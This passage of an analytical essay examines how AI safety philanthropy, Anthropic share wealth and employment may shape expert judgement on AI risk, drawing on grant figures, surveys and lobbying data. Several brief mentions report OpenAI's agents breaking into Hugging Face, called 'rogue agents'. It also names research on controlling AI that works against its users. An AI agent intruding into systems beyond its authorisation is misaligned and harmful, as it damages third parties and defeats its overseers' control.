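Tuna was slower than her colleagues to worry about AI. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she says her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI safety by watching the technology improve and "trusting the colleagues who were closest to it". Her donations are therefore partly a sign that she trusts the grantmakers. An outsider who takes them as a sign that a shrewd businessperson has checked the case for catastrophic risk may be counting the grantmakers' opinion twice.

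In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's recruiters say that most of the money waiting to go into the field is "bottlenecked on a tiny number" of advisers. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fast approval is valuable if AI is moving as fast as Coefficient Giving believes, but it gives fewer people a chance to question that belief.

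The grants determine which groups can grow. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than four times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, is due more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is due $68 million over three.

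Grants also influence who enters the field. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, a research training programme that says 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses have enrolled more than 4,500 people. Their former students work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the United Nations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A senator who hears from a lab researcher, a government evaluator and a nonprofit analyst may therefore be hearing from three people whom the same donor helped into the field, without being able to tell from their current employers.

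Company, government and nonprofit evaluators may rely on the same tests. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench and supported LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. A flaw in Cybench could mislead all three groups.

Funding could shape the field almost entirely by selection, without changing anyone's mind, because people who sign up for a course on AI safety mostly worry about AI already. Funders start to influence their grantees when the grantees try to guess what they want. An adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is one person's memory, and the adviser also works in global health, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI. But the habit would do harm in any field, because a group that guesses will drop some projects that the funder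 would have supported.

### The monopsony argument

The same adviser compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The adviser argues that many grantees have no other funder that could become their main supporter if Coefficient Giving stopped funding them. A single official's doubtful decision can then close an organisation, and nobody can correct it. A scandal at the funder would hurt all its grantees at once. Nonprofits experienced some of this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and they lost the grants its Future Fund had promised.

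The adviser concludes that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. The adviser also runs a consultancy for large donors and a global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money around, and so tells readers to discount the argument. The claim that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as any other funder in almost all cases does need discounting, because Longview moved about a sixth as much as Coefficient Giving for AI safety in 2025.

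A bigger objection is that several funders acting alone will back more bad projects. Suppose a funder has a 70% chance of backing a valuable project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one. With three such funders judging independently, the valuable project's chance of being funded rises to 97%, but the harmful one's rises to 27%. The added risk is worth taking for research that might contradict the field's assumptions, since the worst likely result is a bad paper, but it is far too great for work that might help someone make a pathogen.

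The adviser replies that a handful of funders could consult each other before backing anything dangerous. But funders who consult each other on everything soon stop being independent. The new grantmakers would also lose their independence if they all hired their staff from the old ones.

Some variety already exists among grant evaluators, even when they all advise on one man's money. For its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve outside evaluators in three groups, including one for fairness and another for freedom, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

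Coefficient Giving wants more funders, especially for policy work. It says many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts. It also admits that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, declines some opportunities its advisers consider outstanding, and gives certain conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit. If no other donor funds those groups, their experts will be missing from the debate for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

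### Does the money exaggerate catastrophe and crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that rich backers of effective altruism were drawing talent towards speculative dangers and away from the harms AI was already causing. The movement urges people to give where their money will do the most good, and Moskovitz and Tuna are among its main funders. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would focus lawmakers' attention on the distant future.

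The couple's AI grants probably don't take money from research on bias or fraud. Their other big causes are global health and farm animals, so those would be more likely to lose funding. Work on present harms also has its own donors. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people's jobs, education and democracy. That is about $100 million a year, a little over a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

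It is more plausible that warnings about AI catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms, but the best direct test found no sign of it. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, reading about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This doesn't settle what happens in Washington, because it is harder for a Senate committee to hold hearings on two issues at once than for a reader to worry about both.

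Philanthropic funding has not made existential risk the main worry of AI researchers in general. Few named it as theirs in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. If philanthropy has distorted opinion, it has done so mostly among the specialists and advisers whom policymakers hear from.

The charge of exaggeration is harder to test. Bass expects the alarm to grow with the donors' money, and has good reason to ignore the number of warnings, since anyone who knew the donors' plans could have predicted more of them. But that isn't a reason to think the warnings are false, and some of the evidence of risk, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, didn't depend on grants.

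### Does the money protect Anthropic?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes nearly the opposite charge, that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests and wouldn't fund her group for that reason. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic do have close ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its main safety policy in early 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who helped recommend Epoch AI's latest grant, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

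Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass says it is Good Ventures and that the stake was worth over $7.7 billion by September 2026. If so, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants has more to give away whenever Anthropic's shares rise.

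Elmore has an interest too, because Coefficient Giving turned down her application. It rejects many proposals, including ones it considers good, and could have refused hers for many reasons. Moskovitz also told the *Times*, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to protect the value of those shares.

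A donor's stated views can still differ from what his grantmakers fund. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down", and the big grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI are consistent with that view, but also with simply thinking the research was good. A fairer test would be to compare how often funding goes to applicants who want binding limits on the labs and to similar applicants who don't, but outsiders can't see the rejected applications.

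Groups that want to stop the AI race can also seek funding from Tallinn, who favours speed limits and off-switches. Two of his fund's named evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But Tallinn's fund gave about a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving that year.

Gebru and Elmore could both be right. A funder could favour people who think both that AI may kill everyone and that a careful company should be building it. Grants chosen that way would raise the field's estimates of the danger and make its researchers less likely to recommend stopping AI development.

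### The donors' replies

One defence of the donors is that they had nothing to gain from spreading alarm. Tuna says they first funded AI safety in 2015, when their money came from Facebook and Anthropic was six years from being founded. She argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and much weaker ones to make it safe. The dates rule out Anthropic shares as the original motive, but don't show how the shares have affected later grants.

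People can also become attached to a prediction without making money from it. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, says that the early bets on AI safety have aged well and "look quite prescient". That is arguably true, but a funder who is proud of having foreseen a danger will be reluctant to hear that it has passed.

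Berger also argues that research groups like Redwood, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, would not exist without philanthropy. Governments move slowly, he says, and their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. This is a convincing case for spending the money, and the comparison with climate funding supports it, but his argument doesn't explain why one organisation should choose most of the recipients.

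The most direct defence against the charge of bias is that these funders have paid people to disagree with them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays on how soon human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, and split $225,000 among six of them. (FTX's Future Fund had planned a similar contest, with prizes of up to $1.5 million, before it collapsed.) Most of the winning essays argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many in the field believed. One used interest rates to argue that investors weren't expecting transformative AI within decades, and another put the chance that AI systems would deceive their trainers by default at under 1%.

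In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said that the judges didn't agree with everything in the winning essays, and warned researchers not to treat them as a guide to its preferences. Evidently it knew that people were watching for hints. The prize money was also small, just over 0.1% of the $168 million committed the following year. A prize goes to somebody who has already found time to write an essay, so it doesn't provide the salary a sceptic would need to spend five years on the question.

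The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, is a better test. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

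| Median estimate for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters argued for months, with money on offer for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed their views. About four in ten experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The experts, who were more worried, therefore also had closer links to the donors' movement, though people may have joined it because they were worried.

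This result would have disappointed a funder that wanted only alarming numbers. Open Philanthropy kept funding the institute, which is decent evidence that the institute didn't lose funding over an unwelcome result. But this is only one case, and the funder could have welcomed part of the result, since a 3% chance of extinction is frightening.

The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, 0.38%, is also hard to treat as what an unbiased expert would say. They gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts gave 8.6%, so both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. Being wrong about a mathematics contest doesn't mean they are wrong about extinction.

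A funder can also pay for a finding without publicizing it. When Coefficient Giving appealed for more AI safety funders in 2025, it cited a later survey in which experts and superforecasters expected certain AI abilities to increase the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. The appeal doesn't mention the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. Fundraising appeals aren't expected to be balanced, but a donor who read nothing else would think that superforecasters were simply alarmed about AI.

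### New fortunes from AI shares

Much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that safety nonprofits examine, though most of this money has only been pledged so far.

| Source | Pledged or set aside | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price | No published total |
| Anthropic's employees | About half of them pledge shares, which the company matches | Matching cost Anthropic $541m in 2025 |
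| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, worth about $70bn at the listing price | No grants announced by late October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn for curing diseases and "AI resilience", with at least $1bn for all causes in the year from March 2026 | About $130m in grants announced by mid-2026 |

The $112 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), which adds that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave three shares for every one that early staff pledged.

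The Public Benefit Fund is the least independent of the four. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared Anthropic's announcement with the prospectus it filed eight days later. A wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic now owns the shares, and Anthropic's board decides what to pay out until it approves another arrangement. A gift from the fund would in effect be a gift from the company, and groups like METR refuse such gifts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, but its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund may never support safety research outside the company.

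The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs that programme, and the foundation's wealth is largely its 26% stake in OpenAI. Its early grants went to other causes, including $40.5 million to 208 local organisations in the first wave of its community fund, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The two biggest funders also share some of their people, since the foundation has hired Coefficient Giving's former head of science and health grants.

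The most commonly quoted estimate of giving from this wealth is $37 billion a year, from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, then assumed they would give away 10% a year.

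Both numbers could be badly wrong. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that in earlier waves of wealth even the rich tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, giving from $370 billion would come to $4–6 billion a year. At 5%, roughly what US law requires of private foundations, it would come to about $18 billion. Changes in share prices can also greatly raise or lower the total.

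The estimate covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field, and 5% of $37 billion would slightly exceed the total that the bulletin's 11 grantmakers expected to give to the field in 2026.

Whether this weakens Coefficient Giving's dominance depends on who chooses the grants. Berger expects organisations like his to direct well under half of the new donors' money, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions. Reich thinks busy people who want good results without hiring a large staff will find such organisations attractive. If Anthropic's employees do give their money to Coefficient Giving, the same organisation will be choosing the grants on behalf of more donors.

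If the donors choose for themselves what to fund, more people will be making those decisions, but many of them will have worked at Anthropic and still own its shares. They may sincerely prefer research that makes Anthropic's models safer to research that concludes Anthropic should stop. TNW adds that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for examining AI companies, possibly just when those companies were tempted to cut corners. A nonprofit that got a fifth of its income from each of five Anthropic co-founders would pass the monopsony test because it could survive losing any one of them, but it could lose all five at once if the stock market fell.

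## Whether experts' views differ by employer

If employment or funding biases experts' judgement, experts who work for or are funded by different organisations should answer the same question differently. Several surveys allow this comparison between academics and company researchers. Company researchers trust AI companies more than academics do, but the two groups give the same typical estimate of the risk of human extinction.

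A selection effect could produce a gap between the groups, and influences that act on both groups could hide one, so neither a gap nor the lack of one settles whether funding influences experts' views.

### Universities and companies

The widest gap is in experts' confidence in the companies themselves. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Of those at colleges or universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

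This gap may have causes other than pay. Someone who distrusts AI companies is less likely to work for one, and company staff may know of safeguards that academics haven't seen. Men and women differed even more on another of Pew's questions, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. If the company group had a larger share of men, that could account for some of the difference in trust.

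Still, 39% is a large share to doubt businesses like their own employer. But some of them may work for companies that only use AI, and others may have been thinking of a competitor.

The main evidence on catastrophic risk is the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

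Equal medians can hide a difference between groups, because many people pick round numbers. Suppose a quarter of each group answers exactly 5%. If 45% of academics and 30% of company researchers answer more than 5%, both medians are 5%. Comparing the full distribution of answers would be a better test.

For another question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Company researchers gave a slightly higher median chance of an extremely good outcome than academics did (12.75% against 10%), but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. Even if working for a company makes people more hopeful about AI, it doesn't seem to have made these researchers less worried about an extremely bad outcome.

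The University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, carried out in mid-2024 and published in March 2026, found mostly small differences by employer. O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. These researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, which fits poorly with the idea that company staff simply repeat the sales pitch. Almost none of them named environmental damage, which fits that idea better.

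O'Donovan and colleagues report that 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, but they don't break that figure down by sector. They sorted the answers into 51 categories. Testing that many for differences between sectors at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three by chance, so the small gap on jobs deserves little weight. The gaps on hype and the environment are much less likely to be due to chance.

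In a smaller survey that separated out safety researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Academics and industry researchers gave similar average ratings to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.27 and 3.57), while safety researchers averaged 1.57.

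| Question | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies (McClain and colleagues) | 60% | 39% |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment (Grace and colleagues) | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome (Grace and colleagues) | 10% | 12.75% |
| AI companies should need permission to train on people's work (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 47% | 43% |
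| Hype is the main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 4% | 7% |
| Jobs are the main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 7% | 9% |
| The environment is the main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 2% | 0% |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated, 1–5 (Field) | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field's averages are based on only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, so the difference between academics and industry could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is probably real despite the small sample, but most of the seven came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field worked, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

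Other characteristics often predicted answers better than employer did. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little about it. In the London survey, 10% of researchers who doubted that artificial general intelligence was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was coming. That gap is more than twice the gap between researchers at firms and at universities.

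### Why AI safety leaders give higher numbers

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the next 100 years, the median was 5%.

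The averages, 34% and 14%, are closer together than the medians. Part of the gap may also be due to the date, since the leaders had seen over two more years of AI progress. But the gap is far larger than any difference between universities and companies, and many of these leaders probably depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, so funding might seem to explain it.

A difference in views between employers can't show that funding changed experts' opinions, because experts' beliefs also influence where they work and who funds them. A student who becomes alarmed about AI may join a safety nonprofit and live on a grant from an equally alarmed donor. Ten years later, a survey would find that person more worried than classmates who chose other careers, even if the grant had no effect.

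Selection alone could easily produce a median of 25% at the summit, without anyone changing their mind. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. That is about 270 people, enough to fill the summit four times.

A public event at Harvard shows how strongly self-selection can affect risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event began. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, higher than the safety leaders' median. Most of the audience presumably had no safety job or grant to protect, but they had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

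The leaders' other answers don't look especially self-serving. On average, they leaned slightly against putting more resources into addressing the danger of misaligned AI taking over, the field's traditional concern. When asked to pick up to three areas that most needed more money, only 15% chose technical safety research. They chose advocacy and policy more often, though, and some of them may work in those areas.

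This evidence doesn't rule out that funding influences experts' views. A grant might keep an expert worried about AI risk who would otherwise have become less worried, and a one-time survey can't detect that.

### The dispute over sponsors and wording

Critics have also argued that survey funders influence the answers. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts research. O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' focus on existential risk and to its asking researchers for a probability of extinction. In their view, this treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

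Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

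Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might have been more worried about present harms than about extinction.

Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 to attract people with no particular interest in risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. The median was still 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI.

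Dietterich's refusal is an example of the problem, since it removed a sceptic from the results. Based on a tiny poll of people who declined a later survey, Grace suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. In 2023 that would have been about 1,570 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses. Suppose they would all have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who took part. The median for everyone invited would then be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which Grace reports is 5%, the same as the actual median. Refusals like Dietterich's therefore can't explain the headline figure unless they were much more common than Grace suggests.

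A funder can influence a survey without pressuring the team, by choosing one that already wants to ask about extinction. The public will then hear more about extinction than it would if someone else had chosen the questions, even if the answers are honest and the sample is fair. Grace defends the funding by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little incentive to please a funder, but this doesn't address the effect of a funder's choice of team.

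The wording of a question can change risk estimates enormously. In an experiment that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) discuss in the journal version of their paper, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of very unlikely events. Grace notes that this is a single surprising result, and doubts that researchers who wrote 5% meant a tiny fraction of 1%. The result is still a good reason not to treat the 5% as a precise measurement.

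The London survey has its own problems. Grace points out that it had a response rate of about 4%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey, and that its analysis left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. It also asked an open question about respondents' single greatest worry, which suits a team that wants more attention paid to present harms.

The dispute over question wording matters less when comparing employers, because academics and company researchers saw the same questions. If biased wording raised everyone's estimate by the same amount, the gap between the groups wouldn't change. But wording could still hide a gap if it made 5% seem like the natural answer to people who would otherwise have disagreed.

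### What the surveys leave out

"Industry" covers everyone from OpenAI's staff to engineers at a small software company, and few survey respondents work at frontier labs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 227 gave their type of employer. Nine worked at a frontier AI company and 102 at a university. Nine is far too few to show whether the labs' staff hold different views from other experts.

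Interviews suggest that experts' views might differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about the possibility that AI will take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. All the participants from frontier companies took such scenarios seriously and said that colleagues regularly discussed them. One said that their company's leadership encouraged these conversations, whereas in academia "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something".

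One company employee had the impression that money might mislead academics, but academics attributed their scepticism to past disappointments with AI and to peer review. Sceptical participants replied that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

University researchers are also not a clean comparison group, since many of them, like the professors in the Grey Hoodie study, have taken company money. If company money lowered a person's estimate of some risk by 4 points, and half of the academics in a survey had received it, the average gap between academics and company staff would be only 2 points. If all the academics had received it, there would be no gap, and the survey would seem to show that money has no effect.

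The published comparisons also don't separate people who own shares in AI companies from those who don't. A lab employee with $10 million in shares counts the same as a company researcher with none. An academic who holds shares from an old consulting job counts as a university respondent.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Field heard back from about one in ten of the people contacted. In samples that Grace and colleagues looked up from the 2023 survey, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Giving industry researchers more weight wouldn't change the median, which is 5% in both employer groups, but those who answered may think differently from those who didn't.

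All the numerical comparisons of experts at universities and companies are also old. Researchers answered the surveys in 2023 and 2024, before large advances in AI. Pew's respondents judged the companies almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Opinion in this field can move fast. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

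No survey from 2026 appears to compare estimates of catastrophic risk by employer. The most promising source may be the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which has answered some of the same questions more than once since the summer of 2025. If the institute also recorded when panel members changed jobs, took grants or acquired shares, it could compare their answers before and after. Some people change jobs because they have already changed their minds, so the most useful evidence would be opinions that shifted only after the move.

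## Which way each dependence pushes expert judgement

Calling an expert biased about AI risk leaves open what the expert is biased about. A frontier lab that needs investors has reason to describe its next model as enormously powerful and its current one as safe, so its staff could overestimate one danger and underestimate another. At least five judgements need separating:

- how much harm present products do
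- how capable AI will soon be
- how likely a catastrophe is
- whether a particular company is safe enough
- what regulation is needed

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has for years dismissed human extinction from AI as science fiction. But after Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software, Ng wrote in a 2026 letter in the newsletter The Batch that attackers' use of such tools was a "legitimate risk". He also approved of the White House's voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government. Someone who expected Ng to play down AI risk in general would not have predicted either position.

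### The expected directions

The table shows which way each tie would push an expert who gave in to it. The word in brackets rates the evidence that people with the tie do lean that way. "Moderate" means a direct comparison or a public record of conduct, "weak" means interviews, single cases or findings from a related field, and "none" means the direction is inferred from the incentive alone.

| Dependence | Harm from present products | Capability soon | Chance of catastrophe | Safety of the company concerned | Regulation needed |
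|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company computing, models or data | Lower (weak) | Unclear (none) | Unclear (none) | Safer (weak) | Less (none) |
| Company grant or dual post | Lower (weak) | Higher (none) | Unclear (none) | Safer (none) | Less (weak) |
| Job and shares at a frontier lab | Lower (weak) | Higher (weak) | Either way (weak) | Safer (moderate) | Whatever suits the lab (weak) |
| Grant from a donor who fears catastrophe | Unclear (none) | Higher (weak) | Higher (weak) | Either way (weak) | More, perhaps short of a halt (weak) |
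| Grants or attention for work on present harms | Higher (none) | Lower (none) | Lower (none) | Less safe (none) | More (none) |
| Investment in open models or lightly regulated companies | Lower (none) | Higher (none) | Lower (weak) | Safer (none) | Less (moderate) |

No cell is rated "strong", and even a "moderate" lean could come from selection rather than influence. The "moderate" rating for lab staff is based on the finding that company researchers trust AI companies more than academics do, though few of those researchers worked at frontier labs. The public disagreement is mostly about the chance of catastrophe, and on that question lab staff's incentives could push their judgement either way.

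### The argument that companies gain from alarm

In 2023, according to Business Insider, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that the largest technology firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because they wanted governments to regulate AI strictly. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2025 letter in The Batch, Ng added that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to excite investors, because if a technology could destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot".

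In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists, who thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, had supported bans on selling alcohol. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applies this theory to supporters of AI regulation. His Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the banking reforms after 2008, which he says left the biggest banks bigger.

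In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own benefit.

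Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone makes people think the company's AI is powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for that power than the fear costs the company.
3. Warnings also persuade governments to pass heavy rules.
4. Heavy rules cost rivals more than they cost the company.
5. Company leaders warn for these reasons, and so warn more than the evidence justifies.

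Under the first two, warnings serve as advertising, and under the next two, they serve to hurt competitors. Neither argument is enough to dismiss a warning without the fifth, because a warning can be both profitable and true. Andreessen accepts this in principle. He writes that impugning motives isn't sufficient, and goes on to argue that an AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive.

The accusers also have financial interests. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME, and Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Ng has interests on both sides. He runs a fund that starts AI companies, which gain from free models and light rules, but he also sits on Amazon's board, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* discloses, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, Anthropic's best-known defender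 against Sacks, was a partner at a firm that had invested in Anthropic when he called it "one of the good guys", Fortune (2025) reported.

Andreessen also defines "bootlegger" so broadly that it covers nearly everyone who disagrees with him. He writes that AI safety researchers and ethicists are "paid to be doomers", and that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering panic is probably a bootlegger. His evidence includes a link to a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs, a scholar who annotated the essay, objected that the report's researchers already worked for Stanford and had found many benefits as well as dangers. An investor whose salary depends on AI startups would be a bootlegger for the other side under Andreessen's definition.

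### Checking the argument against what companies did

If alarm were good business for AI companies in general, most of them would pay to spread it. Lobbying totals can't show whether they do, because US disclosure forms record how much a company spent and which topics it lobbied on, but not what it asked for. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gives these totals for the second quarter of 2026. They cover lobbying on every subject, not only AI.

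| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3m |
| Microsoft | About $3m |
| Anthropic | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $1.2m |

Election spending is more revealing, because it supports candidates with known positions. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who propose them. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

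Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York. Anthropic's side backed him, the other side attacked him, and he lost. Meta separately set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. So the industry as a whole doesn't behave as if it wanted heavy rules, and if the capture argument holds at all, it applies mainly to Anthropic.

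The rules that Anthropic supported cost Anthropic little. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers have to publish their safety plans, which Anthropic already did. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes' revenue at the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning in August 2026.

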